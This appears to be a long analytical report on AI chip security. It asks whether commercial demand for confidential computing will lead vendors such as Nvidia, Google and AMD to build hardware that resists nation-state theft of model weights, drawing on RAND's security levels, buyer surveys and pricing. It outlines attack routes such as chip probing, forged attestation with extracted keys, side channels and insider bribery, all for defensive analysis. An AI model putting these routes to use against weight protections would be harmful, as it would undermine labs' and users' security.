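# Whether commercial demand will lead chip vendors to build security that withstands nation-states

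## What state-grade security asks of an AI chip

Confidential computing protects data while a computer works on it. Ordinary encryption protects a file stored on a disk or sent across a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt the file before using it. Other software on the machine, and the people who run the machine, may then be able to read it. Chip companies now sell hardware that prevents much of this exposure, and cloud companies rent it out. Banks, hospitals and governments have obvious uses for it, as do AI companies, whose most valuable property is itself data.

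A trained AI model is a very large file of learned numbers, called weights, and whoever copies the file has the model. A thief avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model.

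AI models run on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Suppose a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable models, rents accelerators in a data center that someone else owns and staffs, and a foreign state wants to steal the model on them. The state can hack the host machine, bribe a technician, open a server and attach a probe, or tamper with the chips before delivery. Could the chips withstand these attacks, and would the vendors that design them, including cloud companies that design their own, ever have a commercial reason to build chips that could? A definite answer to the second question requires first defining what it means for a chip to withstand such attacks.

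### One model, from encrypted file to running chip

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes how an encrypted model moves through a confidential cloud machine. Its example uses an Intel processor and no accelerator, but the same sequence applies to accelerators too.

The lab first encrypts the weights and uploads the file. Cloud staff can copy the file but cannot read it. A key service holds the key, so at this stage only the people who control that service can read the model.

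To use encrypted weights, an ordinary server fetches the key and decrypts them into memory. The operating system can read that memory, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers. Any administrator or intruder who controls either one can therefore read the weights.

Confidential computing moves the decryption into a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a chip or machine whose contents the operator, the host software and other users should be unable to read or alter. Before the TEE receives any key, it must show which chip, firmware and software are running, a process called attestation. The hardware takes cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware, operating system and application it has loaded, and signs a report of them with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. The key service, or a verifier working for it, checks the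 report for genuine hardware, current firmware and a version of the code that the lab has approved. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key so that only this TEE can decrypt it. The TEE then decrypts the weights and begins answering queries, while the host operating system, the hypervisor and other customers on the machine have access only to encrypted data.

Bartock and colleagues claim only that the key stays hidden "under normal operation" and when the machine's owner has patched it and verified its configuration.

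The weights must also cross from the server's processor to the accelerator, and a large model spreads over many accelerators that constantly exchange data. An attacker could tap any of these connections, so each one needs encryption. The chip's compute cores work on unencrypted numbers, so the weights and data must be decrypted by the time they reach the cores. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) singles out the cores as an attractive target for physical attack for this reason.

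Some people can still read the model at the last step. An attacker who can open the machine can read it by probing the chip or its memory, if the hardware does not resist probing. Anyone who can get the manufacturer's signature onto altered firmware can also read it, as can anyone who has extracted the attestation key from a genuine chip, perhaps one bought for the purpose. A fake TEE that signs with that key would receive the model's key like any other TEE, unless the key service also checks which particular chip sent the request.

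The industry acknowledges these limits, though the label "confidential computing" can obscure them. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), a guide from the industry group the Confidential Computing Consortium, describes three stages of adoption, the first of which protects against attacks that start from the host. An earlier Consortium paper (2025) acknowledges that a TEE alone provides only some of the properties needed to keep code and data safe in use. RAND's short guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one company's looser claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, but RAND's own 2024 report found that the GPU versions of the time had no protection against physical attack.

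### RAND's five security levels

The scale usually used to measure security comes from RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with about thirty security and AI specialists. RAND sorted attackers into classes by their people, time and money, then defined a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
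| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders with fewer resources but real access | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

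Chip security is state-grade if it is strong enough for use in a system that meets SL5. The attackers considered at SL5 have ten times the people and a hundred times the budget of those at SL4. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, while SL5-level operations are limited to a handful of top priorities. RAND is also less confident about defense at SL5, writing that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers but that an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so.

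For SL4, RAND recommends confidential computing "when available", on three conditions. The TEE must protect against physical attack. It must run only audited, signed code that is fixed in advance and can output only the model's responses. And the key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it. This last condition is stricter than the NIST workflow, in which an outside service holds the key and releases it on request. A state that broke into that service could get the key without attacking the chip.

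SL5 is much stricter. RAND allows two ways of storing weights at this level. One is a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave per month. The other, which RAND expects every production deployment to use, is a new kind of device modeled on the hardware security module (HSM). An HSM is a hardened unit that performs operations with a secret key but never releases the key. Certificate authorities, which underpin web encryption, protect their most sensitive keys this way. RAND wants to protect an entire model similarly. The weights would exist only inside the device, which could run the model and fine-tune it within narrow limits. The hardware itself, not just signed software, would enforce those limits inside a tamperproof enclosure. For the enclosure, RAND cites "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. This looks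 like a mistake, since the standard has only four levels. RAND adds that meeting the standard may not be enough and that labs should take advice from national security agencies.

RAND knew of no such device in 2024. It also left open how the devices would copy weights to one another when demand rises, how they would synchronize weights during training, and how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from fine-tuning results. It concluded that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

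The specialists disagreed most about the top two security levels. Some thought RAND's SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is the strategic next step for protecting weights, but that it isn't ready for production yet.

These levels are more than two years old, and RAND never offered them as a standard. Labs have mostly adopted the scale without its detailed measures. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adopts RAND's goals but explicitly sets aside its lists of concrete measures. Google recommends its own "2+" level for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that have substantially sped up AI research, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving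 AI. It doesn't recommend SL5 for any model, and it says that the whole field would have to adopt SL4 together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Anthropic names SL4 as the level for the industry, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

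The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the labs, data center operators and government specialists, is working directly on SL5 and produced the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. It wants a lab to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart (2025) guessed in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, that most frontier labs were still finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3.

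### Two lists of features

A chip's security requirements depend on whom it has to keep out. The commercial list has four items and is shorter than the state-grade one. It protects a customer against the host's software, other tenants of the same machine and the cloud's administrators, as long as they work through software.

- A root of trust. This is a small protected part of the chip that holds a unique identity key from manufacture and rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature.
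- Memory isolation. The hardware blocks the host from the memory that a confidential job is using, whatever privileges the host's software has.
- Encrypted connections. Data stays encrypted between the processor and the accelerator, and between one accelerator and the next.
- Attestation, so that the customer can check all this from a distance before sending a key.

The state-grade list keeps those four and adds five more, which follow from RAND's upper levels and from the Task Force's draft.

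1. Resistance to physical attack. The chip package and its memory should withstand probing or detect it, and may erase their secrets in response. Thiergart and colleagues want this wherever confidential data sits unencrypted, which includes the compute cores.
2. Memory integrity protection. Encryption hides data but does not by itself reveal that someone has altered it or put back an older copy. Thiergart and colleagues ask for detection of changes on the links between chips, and an attacker who can reach the memory creates the same need there.
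3. Limits on leakage through side channels. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as the time a computation takes, the power it draws or the radio waves it gives off. RAND's SL5 measures include added noise and delays, and running times that do not depend on the values of the weights.
4. A verified supply chain. Someone who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install a back door beneath every other protection. The buyer therefore needs evidence about who made the part and who handled it, along with X-ray and electrical inspection on arrival.
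5. Independent assurance of design and firmware. Outsiders should audit the code and, for the critical components, prove mathematically that the design does what its specification says. RAND asked for code audits of all hardware already at SL4, and called GPUs and network cards a particularly large gap.

Thiergart and colleagues also want stronger versions of items on the commercial list. They want the accelerator to control its own memory isolation, whereas some current products rely on a TEE in the server's processor. They also worry about composition attacks, in which a compromised host combines individually permitted operations in a way that leaks data. Attestation does not catch this, because every piece of code involved is genuine. As possible remedies, firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as a research design called Ascend-CC does, or the lab could restrict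 itself to a few large, pre-verified blocks of computation. The draft lists the feasibility of both as an open question.

A product can have every security feature on the commercial list and still fail to stop one person who has a probe and an hour alone with the server.

### What the chip cannot do

A chip with all nine features would still be only one part of SL5. RAND counted 38 ways of stealing weights, and many of them don't involve the chip. Its specialists estimated a chance of over 80 percent that a top-priority state operation could recruit an insider through bribery at an average technology company with basic security. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so an attacker will take a less protected copy of the weights if one exists elsewhere.

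Thiergart and colleagues therefore spend most of their draft on other security measures. Their SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. The machines that hold model weights sit in inner enclaves, each within a single building and running only approved software. Shielded racks block radio emissions. The lab assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, which determines how deeply it vets the person in that job, and nobody enters the most sensitive rooms alone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough without government help.

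Some of these measures can at least partly replace chip features. The clearest example is a physical limit on how fast data can leave. RAND's SL4 measures suggest capping total yearly output at around 5 percent of the size of the weights, so that copying the whole file would take twenty years. RAND also advises assuming that the useful content is at least ten times smaller than the file, which cuts the time to two years or less. Such a limit would still seriously hinder an attacker who has compromised all the software in the building, but it doesn't protect against theft of the hardware.

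Guards and locked rooms help with that, but they help a lab that rents its data center less than one that owns it. The guards and technicians in a rented data center work for someone else, so the lab has to rely more on the protection built into the chip. RAND doubted that standard cloud service could meet even its SL4 storage rules, and said any cloud arrangement would need at least a separate room for the lab's machines.

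## What cloud buyers want from confidential computing, and what they pay

Frontier labs are only part of the market for confidential computing. Banks, hospitals, public agencies and companies that handle consumers' private messages also rent confidential machines, and most of them worry about attackers other than foreign intelligence services. A customer who fears a curious cloud administrator gives a chip vendor no reason to build a chip that resists physical probing. The table sorts the main buyers by the attacker they fear and shows how much of the two feature lists each buyer's demand covers.

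| Buyer | Whom the buyer wants to keep out | Features the demand reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated firms, such as banks and hospitals | The cloud company's staff and software, other tenants, remote hackers | The commercial list |
| Governments, and firms that want their data under their own country's law | A cloud company acting on a foreign government's order | The commercial list and, in principle, resistance to physical attack |
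| Consumer companies that promise privacy | Their own staff, the cloud company, anyone pursuing one particular user | The commercial list, plus side channels, the supply chain and outside inspection of software |
| Frontier labs | States that want the weights | Both lists, at least in what the labs publish |

### A survey of 600 technology managers

The industry's headline figure for demand is that 75 percent of organizations are "adopting" confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members sell the technology, used that word in *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* (2025), its December announcement of a survey it commissioned from the market research firm IDC. IDC's analyst, Bues (2025), gives the full results in *Unlocking the Future of Data Security*.

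IDC surveyed 600 managers and more senior staff in July 2025, in Canada, China, France, Germany, India, the UK and the US. Financial services, healthcare and government each supplied 100 respondents, and the other 300 worked in other sectors. Their organizations had between 500 and 10,000 employees, so the sample leaves out the largest banks and technology companies. It also leaves out organizations with little to protect, because every respondent helped to specify or build systems that process confidential or regulated data each week.

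Eighteen percent of respondents said their organization used confidential computing in production, and 57 percent said theirs was piloting or testing it. Another 19 percent planned to deploy it within two years, and 6 percent had no plans. The 75 percent counted as adopters combines the first two groups, so about three in four adopters were still running trials. Production use was highest in financial services, at 37 percent, followed by healthcare at 29 percent and government at 21 percent. In all other industries it was 8 percent.

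Even these numbers seem too high. Only 73 percent of respondents called themselves familiar or very familiar with confidential computing, but 75 percent said their organization was using or testing it. The gap is widest in France, where 73 percent were familiar with the technology and 89 percent reported using or testing it. Some respondents were probably guessing, or counting something broader than confidential computing. Bues also describes the 75 percent inconsistently, as "already using" the technology in the summary but as piloting it or planning to deploy it in the conclusions.

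When IDC asked about obstacles, 84 percent of respondents named the difficulty of validating attestation. About 78 percent called confidential computing a niche technology with limited proof points, and 75 percent cited a lack of skilled staff. Only 21 percent worried about slower performance. These answers provide almost no evidence about price, because IDC did not include cost in its list of ten obstacles. Only one respondent (0.2 percent) chose "Other challenge." The published results also include no question about what an organization would pay.

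Regulation is a clearer motive. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to protect data in use as well as in storage and in transit. IDC found that 77 percent of respondents were more likely to consider confidential computing because of DORA, though two-thirds of those were only "a little more likely". The result is hard to interpret, since 435 of the 600 respondents worked outside the EU and only 22 percent of all respondents rated DORA compliance a top priority.

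The survey's most useful results for chip security are about what respondents fear. In the detailed tables, protection from outside attackers was a top priority for 68 percent of respondents, protection of personal information for 63 percent, and keeping their work private from the cloud company for 55 percent. (The main text gives lower figures for what appear to be the same items, such as 56 percent for outside attackers.) "General security of AI systems", the item that covers model theft, ranked near the bottom at 12 percent. The figure among government respondents was 9 percent.

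IDC also asked which threats organizations needed to prepare for better. The options included remote attackers, ransomware, malicious insiders, and the cloud company's administrators, whom 81 percent selected. Foreign states and people with physical access to the machine were not on the list. Bues does address physical attacks, advising buyers to check that whoever houses their machines maintains "proper physical security". This advice relies on the data center for protection and does not call for changes to the chip.

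The survey is decent evidence that mid-sized organizations with sensitive data are interested in the items on the commercial list, but it doesn't reliably show how much they would spend. It contains no evidence that they want anything on the state-grade list.

### Banks, hospitals and governments

Customers' own statements also suggest this. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), a June product announcement, quotes several companies that build on Google's confidential machines. Olivier Richaud of Symphony, which serves financial institutions, said that moving such customers to a cloud service would have been impossible without confidential computing, and that it gives them guarantees "similar to or better than" those of a service on their own premises. Andy Qin of Vertebrae, whose product processes workplace discussions, wanted hardware-signed proof that both the processor and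 the GPU were running in a TEE. Adi Hirschtein of Duality described healthcare, finance and government customers who train models on sensitive data held in several places.

Google chose these quotations, so they don't show how common such customers are. They do show that confidential computing wins over customers who would otherwise have kept the work on their own machines, so it has to beat the security of an ordinary company server room. None of the customers quoted mentions physical attack. A bank that moves from its own building to a large cloud data center may well feel that its physical security has improved.

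Buyers who want sovereignty see a state as the attacker, and worry that a foreign government will order the cloud company to hand over their data. In the IDC survey, 75 percent of government respondents rated data sovereignty a top priority. Bues lists protection from foreign government orders as a use of confidential computing, since a cloud company that cannot read the data cannot hand it over in readable form. But the cloud company also has physical access to the servers. A court or intelligence agency that can compel it to copy a customer's memory through software might also compel it to let someone open the server. A buyer who takes this threat seriously therefore has a commercial reason to want a chip that resists physical attack, the first item on the state-grade list.

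There is little sign that cloud buyers are asking for security that withstands nation-states. One likely reason is that they can more easily put the machine in a building they control. In an October 2024 IDC survey of government buyers, 34 percent had moved work from the public cloud back to their own premises within the past year. A third of that group gave privacy, compliance or regulation as a main reason.

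In November 2026 Google announced a product aimed at this preference, the TPU 8tx, which it and AMD call the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, Google is pitching the system to governments and regulated companies that want to train and adapt models on private data, and select customers will be able to install it in their own data centers. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, argued that the technology lowers the risk of physical operators reaching sensitive data, even in a third party's facility, which is a much weaker claim than saying it can withstand a nation-state.

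### What a confidential machine costs

Prices are better evidence than survey answers because customers actually pay them. Cloud providers charge little or nothing extra for confidential machines with GPUs.

Google charges extra for confidential computing. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists flat hourly fees for each virtual processor and each gigabyte of memory, which add up to about 7 cents an hour on an AMD machine with 8 virtual processors and 32 gigabytes. A machine with Nvidia's H100, a GPU one generation behind the Blackwell chips, carries a further fee of about $0.98 an hour. Holori's *GCP a3-highgpu-1g Price* lists the ordinary version of Google's one-GPU H100 machine at $10.92 an hour, so the GPU fee adds roughly a tenth to the price. Over a year of continuous use, that fee comes to about $8,600.

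Microsoft seems to charge nothing extra for confidential computing on an H100 machine, at least in some regions. CloudPrice's *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5* lists Azure's confidential machine with one H100 at $6.98 an hour in one US region and $7.89 in two others. VPSBenchmarks' *NC40ads H100 v5 GPU Plan by Microsoft Azure* also lists the non-confidential version at $6.98, but doesn't name a region. Both sites are independent price trackers, and Azure's prices vary by region, so the match is weak evidence at best.

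The Canadian AI company Cohere charges nothing extra for confidential computing. Its Model Vault service runs Cohere's models on machines dedicated to a single customer. In September 2026 Cohere added an encrypted tier that uses Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode alongside Intel or AMD processors, so that neither the cloud company nor Cohere should be able to read a customer's data. Every answer comes with an attestation report. Manoj Govindassamy, who directs model serving at Cohere, said that "as of today" the price is the same as for the standard service (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). That wording leaves room for a later charge, and customers who pay for dedicated machines may already be covering the cost.

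Buyers may value confidential computing at more than the zero to ten percent surcharge they pay for it. Sellers often give away a feature that costs them little or helps them win a contract, and the chips already contain this one. Some buyers care enough about what a provider can see to limit their use of some of the best models available, which is a bigger sacrifice than a surcharge of a dollar an hour. Kerner relays reports that Nvidia, Palantir and the defense contractor Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. Nvidia sent sensitive work to its own models instead, and Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from proprietary cybersecurity work.

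Much of a seller's revenue from confidential computing therefore probably comes from sales it would otherwise lose. That can be a strong incentive, but it ends once the customer is satisfied, and the commercial list is enough for most customers. The existing surcharges don't measure what anyone would pay for a chip that resists probing.

The products on sale also suit smaller models better than frontier ones. Google launched its confidential H100 only as a machine with one GPU, in three zones, according to Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*, so a lab could not use it for a model that runs across many accelerators. In June 2026, Google began previewing confidential machines with a cheaper Blackwell GPU in every region where it offers the ordinary version, Lugani and Narjala report. This suggests that Google expects many more ordinary commercial customers.

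### Consumer companies and Apple's rented GPUs

Apple, Google and Meta all run systems that send phone users' AI requests to data centers, and they promise that nobody there, including the company itself, can read them. A consumer company that makes this promise wants protection from its own employees as well as from outsiders.

In one case, this kind of promise led Google to change an accelerator. It extended its hardware security architecture to TPUs, starting with the sixth generation, to support its consumer system, Private AI Compute. Google says the machines run only attested software, give administrators no way into the workloads and are "hardened against physical exfiltration of data". That last phrase could cover anything from locked racks to chips that detect tampering. Outside reviewers quoted by The Hacker News (2025) found that the system protects users well from malicious insiders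 and outsiders "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose their data. Unusually, Google was the chip's designer, operator and customer, so it did not have to persuade a supplier to do the work.

Apple did have a supplier, which makes its case more informative about Nvidia. It launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on servers built around its own chips. In June 2026 it announced that it would also run the system on Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud, to handle new models that it had built with Google's technology. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* carries over the same five requirements:

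- Stateless computation. The server uses a person's data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees. Technical barriers have to protect the data, and a company policy does not count as one.
- No privileged runtime access. Staff have no special way in, even to fix an outage.
- Non-targetability. An attacker cannot go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system.
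- Verifiable transparency. Outside researchers can inspect the software and check that the servers are running it.

The fourth requirement comes closest to state-grade security. Apple's original description of the system, *Private Cloud Compute*, says the requirement must hold even against "exceptionally sophisticated attackers" who attempt physical attacks on servers in the supply chain.

Apple took the basic protections from chips as their makers sell them: confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, Intel's TDX, which is the equivalent for the server processor, and Google's Titan chip, which checks that a machine starts up with genuine firmware. Nvidia lists a hardware root of trust, encrypted connections, remote attestation and workload isolation for its GPUs, which are the four items on the commercial list. Apple, Google and Nvidia don't describe any change to the GPU itself.

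Apple did not think these protections were sufficient. *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (Converge Digest, 2026) describes a four-level scale for cloud AI that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented at an industry conference that month. The bottom level relies on policy promises. The top level, which Apple claims for its own system, adds defenses against sophisticated side-channel attacks and tampering in the hardware supply chain. Apple says confidential computing alone does not reach that level.

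So Apple and Google built several further layers around the chips.

The first concerns the host's software. Apple does not rely on the TEE alone to keep this software out, partly because of side channels, and it holds all host software to the same inspection and no-access rules as its own code. To make this possible, the two companies wrote an open-source version of the host software (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple also publishes all compiled programs for inspection, and its users' devices send data only to software Apple has approved.

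Apple also keeps its own append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the system. A fake TEE that signs with a key extracted from a chip bought elsewhere would fail because that chip isn't in the ledger. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must rest on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors, so a signing key stolen from one vendor isn't enough to forge it. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), no other cloud customer tracks a provider's hardware so closely.

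Inside the confidential machine, a separate process first handles each request's incoming data, and Apple replaces shared software processes after a short time. The attested keys sit in their own virtual machine, away from outside input.

Physical protection is the weak part of the arrangement. Apple's announcement describes no guards, sealed racks or tamper-detecting enclosures for the machines in Google's buildings. The ledger would expose a swapped component but not a probe attached to a registered machine, because the probe would leave the ledger unchanged. Apple already relied on other companies for physical security in its original system, and an audit report on that system's provisioning names the data center companies Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC as the providers (Apple, 2026).

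Non-targetability makes this tolerable for Apple's purposes. Someone who breaks open one server can read only the requests that happen to arrive there and cannot steer a chosen person's requests to it. If the system has thousands of servers, each break-in exposes a small, random share of the traffic. But every group of servers that answers requests has to hold a complete copy of the model, so a state that wants the weights can break into any group. Apple's design therefore protects a lab's weights much less than a user's messages, even with the same chips.

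InfoQ notes that the financial terms are undisclosed, so it is also hard to say how much Apple paid for any of this. It quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a defense systems architect, who thinks Apple needed Google's models and had to find a way to run them without damaging its reputation for privacy. If he is right, security was a condition on a deal that Apple wanted for other reasons. Sandhu also asks what will happen when a government serves Google with a demand that Apple would have fought in court.

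Apple is about as demanding as a commercial buyer gets, and its requirements go beyond the commercial list to include side channels, the supply chain and outside inspection of software. But it met them mainly with software, record-keeping and cooperation from Google. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla promise that the improvements will benefit all of Google's cloud customers, and they may. The visible result for Nvidia was a prestigious sale of its existing GPU.

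### What the labs ask for

Frontier labs have asked for more. In May 2024, OpenAI called for extending confidential computing from server processors to accelerators, and the first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mentioned TPUs with confidential computing. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, goes into more detail. It is a guide to running AI models without exposing users' data or the model itself.

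A lab's interest in confidential computing is partly commercial. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a lab with this technology could place its model with a cloud company, with a smaller provider close to the users, or on a customer's own premises, without giving any of them the weights. Each option opens a market that the lab might otherwise avoid, and in each the lab may be guarding against theft by a business partner.

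The other reason is theft by states. For models dangerous enough to need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeat RAND's conditions, including that the TEE must protect against physical attack. They add that a lab may want to isolate such a model's weights from the start of training, so that even the lab cannot read them directly. Anthropic, which spends heavily on accelerators, is thus asking for features that protect against states.

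The request has limits, though. The guide covers running finished models but not training them, and it leaves out the security of the connections between accelerators, which any large model depends on. It accepts accelerators with confidential computing built in, but a lab could also follow it by buying accelerators that have none, or leaving it switched off, and attaching them to a TEE on the server's processor.

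Google's and Anthropic's current policies are no stricter on this point, and both companies can still buy or build accelerators whose security a person with a probe could defeat.

Purchases so far suggest that the labs use this freedom. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), Google's November 2026 announcement of the 8tx, counted frontier labs among nearly 100 existing TPU customers. If the 8tx is the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, those labs had signed up for TPUs without that feature. They may have negotiated other safeguards, and they had good reasons to take whatever computing power they could get. But they did not wait for the feature, and Google aimed it at regulated companies and governments.

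## What the vendors have built, and which attacks they exclude

Nvidia was the first company to sell confidential computing on a GPU, starting with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It has extended the feature in both generations since. Most of the progress has been in how many GPUs can share one confidential job and whether the traffic between them is encrypted. Frontier models need many accelerators, so a lab can use the feature only if it works at that scale.

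### From one GPU to a rack

Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the first two generations work. The TEE begins on the server's processor as a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's software cannot read. Because the GPU cannot read that memory either, Nvidia's driver encrypts each piece of data inside the virtual machine and places it in a "bounce buffer", ordinary memory that anything on the server can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted copy and decrypts it internally. Results return the same way.

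Both ends of the link between processor and GPU count the messages and check a cryptographic tag on each one. If someone on the host alters a message or resends an old one, decryption fails. This gives the link the tamper protection that the state-grade list requires for connections. In confidential mode, Nvidia also turns off the GPU's debugging port and performance counters, and limits the information about the GPU that is available to the server's remote-management controller.

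Hopper's main weakness was that its standard confidential mode gives a virtual machine only one GPU. An H100 has about 80 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a frontier model. A second mode joins eight GPUs, but the traffic between them travels unencrypted over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. With a compatible processor, a Blackwell GPU can also exchange encrypted data with the virtual machine directly, without a bounce buffer.

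The third generation, Rubin, extends the protection to a full rack. Nvidia describes its Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain containing 72 GPUs, 36 of Nvidia's own Vera processors, and the connections among them. VentureBeat called it the first rack-scale platform to cover all three.

| Generation | Most GPUs in one confidential domain | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One, or eight in a special mode | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode |
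| Blackwell, eight-GPU servers | Eight | Encrypted |
| Rubin, NVL72 rack | 72 | Encrypted |

Nvidia now offers everything on the commercial list at a scale that suits large models. But a training run can use thousands of GPUs across many racks, and the lab has to protect traffic between racks separately.

### Confidential Bare Metal

In October 2026 Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, a version of the feature aimed at AI labs. It lets a lab run its models on bare-metal servers in someone else's data center and manage all the software itself, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch. A bare-metal server is one that a single customer rents whole, without the cloud company's hypervisor underneath.

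The new bare-metal mode changes whom the lab has to trust. In a confidential virtual machine, the hardware shuts out the host's software and everyone who administers it. The bare-metal mode has no such division because the lab runs the host. Nvidia's documentation places the infrastructure's owner outside the trust boundary but says that the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted".

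That arrangement suits a lab that worries mainly about the company it rents machines from, or one that wants speed and direct control. Lambda, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's machines, lists bare-metal access for "uncompromised performance and security" among the common needs of teams that train and serve frontier models. The arrangement is less suited to defending against a state that recruits one of the lab's own administrators. An operating system that the lab's staff can log in to and change does not meet RAND's SL4 conditions for a TEE, although a lab could lock its system down enough to come close.

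Confidential Bare Metal is probably the clearest case so far of lab demand shaping a vendor's security product. Nvidia markets it on its product page to "frontier model builders" who want to expand across global infrastructure. Nvidia has also published a reference design for companies that want to install proprietary models in a customer's environment, and it tells those customers that they can keep sensitive data in-house, depend less on metered access to a lab's service and predict their costs better. Dell and SpaceXAI already use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on customers' premises, and Cohere plans to add the bare-metal mode to its Model Vault service.

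Cloud companies are also expanding the supply of confidential computing. Google Cloud started with a single-GPU H100 machine and is extending support to machines built on the GB300 NVL72, a 72-GPU Blackwell rack. Sina reports that CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale also support Nvidia's confidential computing.

The demand seems to have led more to a new way of using the chips than to new chips. The launch extended support to Grace Blackwell racks that customers were already buying, and changing who runs the software on a server doesn't make its circuits harder to probe. With the landlord's software gone, physical access is also one of the main ways a landlord's employee can still attack the machine.

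### Google, Amazon, AMD and Microsoft

Google comes closest to Nvidia among the companies that design their own accelerators, with Private AI Compute for consumers and the TPU 8tx for cloud customers. The 8tx uses AMD's Epyc server processor as its host, so AMD's limits on what its processor protects probably apply to part of Google's system too.

AMD's processors supply half of the TEE in many of Nvidia's confidential machines and now serve Google's as well, but AMD's own Instinct MI300X accelerator, which competes with Nvidia's H100, came out in 2023 without a comparable TEE. Helios, AMD's 72-GPU rack, gives the company a chance to catch up because it designs both the processors and the accelerators in it. The industry standard TDISP already sets out how a processor's TEE can admit a device such as a GPU, and AMD published its own scheme based on TDISP in 2023.

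Amazon relies mainly on the server around the accelerator for security. Its Nitro system moves the work of a hypervisor onto separate cards, and Amazon says this design prevents its staff from logging in to a customer's machine or reading its memory. In April 2024 Amazon said it planned to let customers send encrypted data from an isolated part of the server directly to its Trainium2 accelerator. It is much less clear how much a customer can now verify by attestation about a Trainium chip than about an Nvidia GPU.

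Microsoft rents out confidential machines with Nvidia GPUs but uses its own accelerator, Maia, mainly for its own services and OpenAI's models. A company that designs, houses and operates a chip has less reason to prove to outsiders that the chip is secure. OpenAI might still want that proof when its weights run on Microsoft's hardware, but a single large partner can negotiate for it privately.

The differences matter because labs use chips from several suppliers. Anthropic, for example, uses Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. The blogger elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a model is only as secure as the least secure chip and data center it runs on. If so, Rubin's encrypted links help a lab only to the extent that it keeps the same weights off less secure machines. They also give Nvidia little advantage in selling to a lab that intends to use every accelerator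 it can get.

### What outsiders could verify

Nvidia publishes an outline of its design but keeps most of the details secret, so researchers have had to reconstruct them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) combined scattered documents with experiments and filled the remaining gaps with "well-reasoned speculations". *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account so far of what an outsider can check.

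The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked on an H100 attached to an AMD processor. They modified the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver to watch its exchanges with the GPU. For the closed parts, they swapped in altered libraries and observed what they could indirectly. They then compared the results with Nvidia's patents.

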